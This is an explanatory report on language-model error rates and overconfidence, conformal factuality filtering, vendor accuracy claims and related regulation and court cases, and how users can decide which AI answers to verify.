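Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six flagship models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Discarding answers with less than 90% confidence would have removed none of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers.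 Its confidence in those averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The same cutoff would have removed its other 26 answers, of which 18 were right and eight were wrong. The grading program sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

Overconfidence can be much greater on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the conjectures.

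Models also tend to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in answers given by the assistant with its confidence in the same answers given by the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave them but as high as 60% when the assistant did. Asking for a confidence score in a new conversation that presents the answer as someone else's may therefore help.

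### Answering only when the score is high

A system can use these scores to abstain on the questions it is least confident about, which researchers call selective answering. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked questions by the gap between the probabilities a model gave its top two options. A Qwen model got 43.9% of the English questions wrong, but only 21.7% of the 40% it was most confident about and 9.8% of the top 20%. In Arabic, its error rate fell less, from 57.0% overall to 35.4% for the top 20%. The error rate of another model, Jais, fell from 63.1% to 44.8% on the English questions. The benefit depends on how well the scores rank the answers, so the library can't assume that a reduction measured on another model or in another language will apply to its own system.

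A guarantee for selective answering can limit wrong answers as a share of all questions or as a share of the questions answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some methods control only the share of all questions. An assistant can keep that share low by rarely answering, even if the answers it gives are unreliable.

Readers usually care more about the error rate among the answers they see. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for controlling it. For each possible cutoff, the system computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate of the checked answers that the cutoff would let through. It then chooses the most permissive cutoff whose bound meets the target.

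The library could apply a simple version to its 300 checked answers. Suppose the staff fix a cutoff before looking at the marks, 200 answers score above it, and all 200 are right. By the rule of three, the error rate among answers that pass the cutoff is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The assistant would abstain on questions like the other 100, whose answers include all six errors. If one of the 200 were wrong, the bound would rise above 2%. If the staff tried many cutoffs and kept the one that looked best, the bound would have to account for that choice.

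### Conformal factuality

Long answers often mix true and false claims, so withholding the whole answer can waste a lot of correct text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting only the doubtful claims. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. Have people check every claim in the answers to n calibration questions.
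3. For each of these questions, find the lowest cutoff that leaves no false claim in the answer.
4. Sort the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of answers with a false claim.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

Suppose an answer about a printer makes four claims: he worked in Basel (scored 0.9), printed herbals (0.7), was born in 1512 (0.6), and died in Lyon (0.4). Only the birth year is wrong. The lowest safe cutoff is just above 0.6, which removes the birth year but also the true place of death. If an answer contains no false claims, its lowest safe cutoff is zero.

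Suppose the library checks the answers to 99 calibration questions and wants 90% of its filtered answers to be free of false claims. Here α is 0.1, and (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the library uses the 90th smallest of the 99 cutoffs. If that cutoff is 0.72, the system deletes every claim scoring below 0.72 from a new answer. For a 99% target, the library would use the 99th cutoff, which is the strictest. A 99.5% target would require a 100th cutoff, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete every claim.

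### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Any one of them was therefore equally likely to be the new question. Random sampling from an unchanging stream of questions meets this condition.

If the staff also checked the answer to the new question and found its lowest safe cutoff, they would have 100 cutoffs. Because the questions are exchangeable, the new question's cutoff is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, assuming no ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, at most 89 of the calibration cutoffs are below it, so it can't be higher than the 90th smallest calibration cutoff, which the library uses. The library's cutoff is then strict enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. This argument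 depends only on the rank of the new question's cutoff, so the staff never need to find the cutoff itself.

The proof assumes nothing about how the model works or how good the scores are. The system would meet the target even with random scores, but it would have to delete many more true claims. If there are no ties, Mohri and Hashimoto's formula also shows that the chance of an answer without false claims exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the system isn't much stricter than it needs to be. In the library's example, the chance is exactly 90%.

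That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the library might have drawn. With 99 questions, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also depends on correct marking. If a model judge marks the calibration claims and misses some false ones, the system will let similar false claims through.

### What the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three test sets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five further answers to the same question, then filtered out claims with low scores. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

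The losses can be much larger. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to models that searched for documents in up to three rounds before answering. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google searches (Natural Questions) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Test set | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
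|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions with a 95% target, 96.4% of answers were successes, mainly because nine in ten were empty. More than a quarter of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. To interpret a claim that a system is "95% factual", a user also needs to know how often it returns an answer and how many of those answers are right.

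The small calibration sets explain part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh used 30 calibration questions at a time. For a 95% target, the rank of the score used as the cutoff is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the worst calibration question set the cutoff. With 99 questions, the system would use the 95th smallest score and could ignore the four worst. The figures are also rough, because only about three of the 30 test answers on Natural Questions had any claims left at the 95% target. GPT-4o-mini graded its own claims, so some that it called supported may not have been.

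Better scores let the filter keep more claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) combined four scores and used checked answers to choose their weights. On medical questions with a 90% target, the filter kept an average of 39% of the claims, compared with 24% when it used only agreement among repeated answers.

Cherian and colleagues also developed a version that lowers the promised reliability when meeting the target would remove too much of the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the system had to delete nearly all of the answer to promise a 90% probability of no false claims, but could keep almost everything at 63%. In tests, the stated probabilities roughly matched how often answers were free of unsupported claims. Readers learn more from these probabilities than from a fixed promise,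 though many would not want medical advice with a 37% chance of containing an error.

### An average over questions

Conformal factuality gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over questions but not for each question or kind of question. If 90% of the library's questions are about common subjects and 10% are about obscure ones, the system could meet its 90% target even if every answer about an obscure subject contained a false claim, as long as no answer about a common subject did. The guarantee would then be no help to a reader who asks only about obscure subjects.

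Cherian and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in GPT-3.5-Turbo's short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the scores were too weak for a stricter standard. With one cutoff for everyone, the filter was less reliable for people whose articles had few readers. When the cutoff varied with an article's popularity, the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones, and its reliability was about the same for all groups.

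Ideally the guarantee would hold for each question separately, which statisticians call a conditional guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this is impossible without strong assumptions. The calibration set may contain no question exactly like the new one. Unless we assume that similar questions have similar error rates, checking other answers can't rule out that the model fails on this one. For predictions of a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, a method that guarantees every case must give infinitely wide ranges. Similarly, filtering an answer to meet such a guarantee would leave little or nothing of it.

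A weaker guarantee doesn't help much if it must cover every possible group. To get 95% reliability in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions, we could aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it (0.5/10). Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this. For the library, a 99.5% target would take at least 199 calibration questions, and with only 199, the worst one would set the cutoff.

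Choosing a few groups in advance is more practical. The library could calibrate separate cutoffs for common and obscure subjects, and the same proof would apply within each group. But only about ten of 99 randomly chosen questions would be about obscure subjects. With ten questions, the cutoff's rank is 11 × 0.9, rounded up to 10, so the worst of the ten would set it. The staff would do better to check extra questions about obscure subjects.

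Cherian and colleagues fit the cutoff as a function of features such as topic and popularity, without splitting the data. The guarantee then holds for every group included in the function, even if the groups overlap. It doesn't hold for a single question or for a group that was left out. Adding more groups can make the filter remove more claims.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to sets of answers. The system samples many answers to a question and keeps those that pass a cutoff based on the question's features, so that the set contains at least one right answer with the promised probability. In simulations, a single cutoff for all questions produced sets that contained a right answer less often than promised for hard questions and more often for easy ones. The feature-based cutoff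 stayed close to the promised rate at every level of difficulty. Ye and colleagues also offer a stricter version whose guarantee holds for most individual calibration sets, not only on average over them. In both versions, the reader still has to work out which answer in the set is right.

### Recalibrating after the model changes

Exchangeability can fail when either readers' questions or the model changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) examined what happens when a model's settings change after calibration, using eight small models on four sets of multiple-choice and classification tasks. For each question, the system returned a set of options that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time.

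The audit used the same questions and trained models throughout but varied two settings that operators often change. These were numerical precision, which operators lower to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. Combining three levels of precision with four temperatures gave twelve configurations.

Doula and Mühlhäuser then ran the models at the lowest precision and the lowest temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the returned options included the right one 90.2% of the time when the calibration used the same configuration. When the calibration used one of the other eleven configurations, the rate averaged 63.9%, and the worst configurations averaged 50.8%. The effect was smaller on CommonsenseQA, where the rate fell from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%. On another set, some models lost more than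 ten percentage points and others improved.

Changing the temperature can break the guarantee because it changes the scores. Suppose the library calibrates at a high temperature and gets a cutoff that keeps every option to which the model assigns at least 15% probability. The model gives its first choice 40%, its second choice 20%, and eight others 5% each. At a quarter of that temperature, the same model gives its first choice about 94% and its second about 6%. The old cutoff now excludes the second choice even if it is right, although the model ranks the options as before.

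Mixing calibration data from all twelve configurations didn't solve the problem, and the rate on MMLU-Pro was still only 68.6%. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the most cautious of the twelve cutoffs restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases, but the system then returned more options per question. This method works only for configurations the operator has tested. The audit used small models and fixed lists of options, so it doesn't measure how far a large assistant's free-text answers would fall short after an update.

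Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with free text when they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. In another test, they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

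The library would therefore have to recalibrate whenever the vendor changed the model, its settings or its search tool. It could reuse the 99 questions if the vendor hadn't trained on them and readers were still asking similar ones. The staff would have to collect new answers, score the claims again, and check any claim they hadn't already marked. Until they finished, the old cutoff would carry no guarantee. If the vendor didn't announce a change, the staff might not know they needed a new cutoff.

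## What vendors report and what the law requires of them

Most users cannot sample a log or adjust a cutoff, so they rely on what the vendor states about errors. Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the errors that remain after all checking. Vendors describe it with a general warning, a claim of improvement over an earlier version, a benchmark score, or an error rate on real traffic.

### Four ways of stating the risk

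A disclaimer such as "AI responses may include mistakes" is true whether an assistant gets one answer in 10,000 wrong or four in ten. Readers can infer that the error rate isn't zero, but if the same line appears under every answer, it can't help them find the wrong ones. Google was slightly more specific in a 2026 statement about its AI Overviews, saying that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information" (quoted in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). That rules out an error rate of 50%, but it is consistent with both 9%, the rate Oumi measured, and 0.9%.

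A relative claim gives the ratio between two error rates without giving either rate. OpenAI's figure of roughly 60% lower error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol could describe a drop from 20% to 8% or from 1% to 0.4%.

A reported reduction in errors also depends on which errors the vendor counted at the start. *Hardening The Shell*, from Tortus, whose software writes notes of medical consultations, reports that a correction step removed 92.7% of hallucinations. This is a share of the 193,410 hallucinations that Tortus detected, so any it missed are absent from both the before and after counts. If Tortus had detected 80% of all hallucinations and the step removed none of the others, the true reduction would be 0.8 × 92.7%, or 74%. The paper also reports that the step resolved every unsupported claim in 81% of the more than 150,000 consultations with identified hallucinations. The two percentages can't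 come from the same count, because the second leaves at least 28,500 consultations with one or more unresolved claims, while the first leaves only about 14,100 hallucinations.

Benchmark scores let a reader compare models tested in the same way, but they only measure performance on a fixed set of questions. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking, for example, was several times higher on prompts representative of real conversations than on public question sets.

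An error rate measured on real traffic comes closest to what a user wants to know, but it averages over everyone's prompts. OpenAI's separate figures for law, finance and three other fields are therefore more useful to someone who works in one of them, although a language model graded the answers.

### Pieces Technologies and "<1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, announced in August 2023 that it had produced more than a million summaries and that its "severe hallucination rate" was less than 0.1%. A line at the top of the announcement called the same figure the "hallucination rate", omitting "severe". The company credited the low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so the figure may describe summaries that people had already corrected. It did not explain how it counted errors. It expected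 to reach less than one severe error per million summaries.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists the rates advertised by 2024 as less than 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and less than 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, and each is a hundredth of the 2023 figure.

At least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's software. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety.

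In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The company objected that its agreement with the state doesn't mention safety and deals only with how the company reported hallucination rates within a severity-based classification. It added that no industry-wide classification existed for such summaries, and that it had spent several years building one.

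The two sides settled in 2024 through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", with no financial penalty. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, sets out three duties for the company:

- It must clearly and conspicuously disclose the metrics and benchmarks behind its marketing.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses of its products.
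- It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or about how it measures accuracy.

The duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state. According to Pieces, the attorney general can end them on request after one year.

The settlement left open whether the advertised rate was true. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would have required about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so checkers would have had to read about one in 18. The 2023 claim of less than 0.1% needed only about 3,000 clean checks. The hoped-for rate of one in a million would have needed three million, about three times the number of summaries the company had announced.

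Counting the errors that customers report takes far less work, but it misses errors they overlook. Suppose hospital staff had reported 20 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, or 0.37 per 100,000. If they noticed and reported only one in ten, the true rate would be 3.7 per 100,000. The figure "<1 per 100,000" also doesn't specify a unit. If it meant claims and each summary contained 20 of them, up to one summary in 5,000 could have a severe error.

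A severe hallucination rate also leaves out most of what can go wrong in a summary. In Stanford (2026), feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Doctors reported no potential for severe harm, so a vendor that published only a severe hallucination rate for these summaries would have reported zero. The one summary that a doctor rated as likely to cause moderate harm did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of antibiotics, though independent reviewers judged that this summary posed no risk.

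### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Their instructions for use must state their accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Providers write these instructions for the organizations that deploy a system, so the people affected by its output may never see them.

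A system can be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as an MRI scanner does. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* commentary stresses that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A chatbot for general questions, or the library's assistant, would therefore not normally have to declare its accuracy under Article 15, but the same model sold to grade exams probably would.

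The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) explains that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task. Providers choose the metrics, justify them in their technical documentation, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they assess their own compliance.

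This allows figures that are correct but uninformative. The paper's example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate. A technical standard on accuracy is being prepared, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedures and leave most decisions about acceptable errors to providers.

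These duties don't apply yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late.

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

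Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the postponement left unchanged the duties already in force for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties that began in August 2026.

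### Warnings in court

The best-known ruling on error warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes the ruling as resting on three independent grounds.

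The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's index ended. Within 90 minutes, he knew that the allegation was false.

Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm and refused to treat a publisher as negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

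Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but notes that lawsuits of this kind would end if such warnings were enough to defeat liability. The ruling doesn't go that far, because Riehl had other reasons to doubt the answer. The case would be harder if a reader had seen the same warning and believed the allegation.

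In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results. It found Google liable because the overviews were Google's own statements and included claims that none of the linked sources made. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, Google faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the false claims.

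The Munich order is a preliminary injunction, and Google has announced an appeal. German law isn't settled on whether an AI answer is the provider's own statement. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision that approached this question differently.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation precedents and left newer questions for later, including Starbuck's claim, based on the chatbot's answers, that Google deliberately biased the model against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this argument as a way of proving "actual malice", the fault that public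 figures must show in US defamation cases. The chatbot's answers about its own programming would also have to be checked for errors.

In all three cases, the plaintiffs were the people the false answers described. The rulings therefore don't show how far a warning protects a vendor against a claim by a user who lost money by relying on a wrong answer.

### A minimum useful statement

To interpret an error rate, a reader needs some information about how the vendor obtained it. The table lists nine pieces of this information and what can go wrong if the vendor leaves each one out.

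| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | The rate may come from a version with search, while the reader uses one without it |
| Date | The vendor may have replaced the model since the test |
| Target population | A rate on difficult prompts may be far above the rate in ordinary use |
| Definition of error | A "severe hallucination rate" may leave out omissions and lesser errors |
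| Denominator | One error per 100,000 claims could mean one per 5,000 summaries |
| Marking method | Customers' reports miss the errors that nobody noticed |
| Confidence interval | No errors in 300 answers and none in 300,000 both give a rate of 0% |
| Untested kinds of question | Readers may apply the rate to subjects that nobody checked |
| Severity | A misspelled name and a wrong drug dose each count as one error |

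Severity needs a definition that other people can apply. In its guidance on AI-written clinical notes, Abridge calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely have a negative effect on care or has a non-trivial chance of leading to substantial harm. Claims with a relatively low risk to patients count as "moderate". A hospital could have its own doctors apply these definitions to a sample and see whether their ratings match the vendor's.

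Suppose the library's staff also grade their six errors and find that one, a wrong deadline for a grant application, could have cost a reader money. They could publish this:

> In November 2026, our assistant used the vendor's standard model with web search on. We checked 300 of its answers from that month, chosen at random from all those it gave to readers' questions that our encyclopedia can settle. Staff compared each answer with the encyclopedia and counted it as wrong if it contained a false statement. Six answers (2%) were wrong, and the assistant never declined to answer. The 95% confidence interval for that month's error rate is 0.9% to 4.3%. Three of the 30 answers on obscure subjects were wrong, compared with three of the 270 on common ones. One error could have cost a reader money, and the other five were minor. We have not tested questions that the encyclopedia doesn't cover.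 These figures may not apply after a change to the model or its search tool.

The counts let readers calculate intervals themselves. One serious error in 300 gives a Wilson interval of about 0.1% to 1.9%, so the staff shouldn't describe the rate of such errors as "under 1%".

### Why vendors avoid a single rate

Vendors have reasonable objections to publishing a single error rate. An average over poems, programming and medical questions describes none of them well, and the rate can change with every update. Pieces argued that its field had no common scale of severity, and without one, two companies' rates aren't comparable. Privacy rules can also make errors harder to measure. Tortus found that its data retention policies made testing on real consultations technically challenging.

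A precise claim also carries legal risk. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns companies that Texas may scrutinize any public statement, including blog posts and interviews, as a possible deceptive practice. Texas investigated Pieces over a specific number, while the Georgia court counted general warnings in OpenAI's favour. A cautious lawyer might well advise a vendor to publish only general warnings.

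The first objection is a good reason to publish several error rates instead of one, and OpenAI's figures for five fields show that a vendor can do so. There is no common severity scale, but a vendor can print its own definitions next to the numbers. It can protect privacy by sampling conversations from users who have consented and publishing only the counts, though it should say whom the sample leaves out.

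As for legal risk, Texas objected to a rate it considered inaccurate. The settlement requires Pieces to disclose its metrics more clearly but does not require it to stop using them. A vendor that publishes its sample size, marking method and interval has evidence to show an investigator. A large company could also manage the work, since checking 300 random answers in each of ten fields, at ten minutes an answer, would take 500 hours.

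## How users can decide which answers to check

Even readers who know everything about an assistant's error rate must still decide which answers to check. An answer may come with a warning, a confidence score or a source link, which is useful if it leads people to follow fewer wrong answers while still following the right ones.

### Warnings, doubts and links

General warnings help users spot slightly more fabrications. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people each rated 18 answers from ChatGPT. Six were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. Those who saw it recognized 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 25% and 48% for those who didn't, and they rated genuine answers no lower.

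Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them. The library's statement that 3 of 30 answers on obscure subjects were wrong is one such description.

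Stronger warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to use an assistant. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants cards about specific risks, each with an example conversation about health. These participants rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, against 3.13 for people who saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. Those who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

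Four experiments recorded separately how often people followed a model's wrong answers and its right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used questions from the US law-school admission test and counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used difficult medical questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions about little-known facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In all four experiments, half of the model's answers were wrong. Each row of the table compares a plain answer with the same answer plus one addition.

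| Addition | Experiment | Followed wrong answers | Followed right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disclaimer | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | *I'm Not Sure, But…* | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| "It's unclear, but…" | *I'm Not Sure, But…* | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% |
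| Uncertainty score for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Uncertainty score for each word | Villavicencio and colleagues | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Source links | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |

The disclaimer, the first-person doubt and the source links reduced reliance on wrong answers but not on right ones. Highlighting reduced reliance on both, while explanations increased it. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The disclaimer may help only on some tasks, since it brought no clear improvement when people had to estimate numbers.

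Users respond strongly to expressions of doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Hedging helps users decide which answers to check only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong, and Sadi and colleagues found that hedging was a weak guide to errors.

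Numerical scores did not reduce reliance on wrong answers, and could discourage checking. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed a score for each step of the model's reasoning, people clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and were no more accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer raised people's confidence in their own answers by 11 percentage points and their accuracy by 6. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their confidence rose by 16 points and their accuracy by 7.5.

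These scores describe single answers, so the results may not apply to a published average such as the library's 2%. The library would probably lose little trust by publishing its interval. Earlier research summarized in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) found that admitting uncertainty about a number lowers trust only slightly, and that a numerical range lowers it less than a statement in words does.

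Longer explanations make answers more convincing without making errors easier to spot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People who read the standard explanations scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Using the models' internal probabilities gave scores of 0.75 to 0.78. Matching the explanations' wording to those probabilities narrowed the gap, but people did not answer more questions correctly.

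Links help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. When the model was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long per question. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

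### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

error probability × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

Suppose a library reader can look up an answer in two minutes and would catch 90% of errors. On common subjects, where 1.1% of answers are wrong, the reader would catch about one error per 100 checks, which take 200 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average only if an uncaught error would waste more than 200 minutes. On obscure subjects, where 10% of answers are wrong, the reader would catch about one error per 11 checks, so the threshold is 22 minutes.

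The overall error rate of 2% gives a threshold of 111 minutes, which is too high for obscure subjects and too low for common ones. If an error would waste an hour, a reader using this threshold would check nothing, although each two-minute check on an obscure subject would save 5.4 minutes on average. If an error would waste 150 minutes, the reader would check everything, although a two-minute check on a common subject would save only 1.5 minutes on average.

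The staff's figures come from a small sample, so these thresholds are uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two error rates give thresholds of about 9 to 64 minutes for obscure subjects and 69 to 590 minutes for common ones. The ranges don't overlap, so the advice to check obscure subjects first doesn't depend on the exact rates.

The 90% catch rate may be too high for a quick look at a link. If a check caught only 37% of errors, the threshold for obscure subjects would rise from 22 to 54 minutes. Better tools can make checking faster. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw relevant passages checked answers faster than people who had the full document, and about as accurately. People who saw a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

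The same reasoning applies to choosing between two checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares the extra effort a stronger check takes with the extra errors it catches. If spending ten more minutes with a specialist source would raise the catch rate from 90% to 99%, the extra time would be worthwhile on obscure subjects only if an uncaught error would waste more than about 1,100 minutes, or 18 hours.

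A check can also raise false alarms, and the time spent resolving them counts as part of the effort of checking. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested automatic citation checkers, concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly where false citations are common or where people review the flagged citations.

Users who don't know a model's error rate on a subject can use its confidence score, if the product shows one, to choose which answers to check. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends treating low confidence as a reason to check an answer, but not treating high confidence as a guarantee that the answer is correct.

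### Many answers in one piece of work

People often combine many answers in a report or a talk. If each of 50 answers has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if time is limited and every check takes equally long, the best plan is to start where a check reduces the expected error most. Suppose 45 of the 50 answers are about common subjects and five are about obscure ones, and the reader has ten minutes, enough to check five. Checking the five obscure answers would cut the chance that the report contains an error from 64% to 42%, while checking five common ones would cut it only to 62%.

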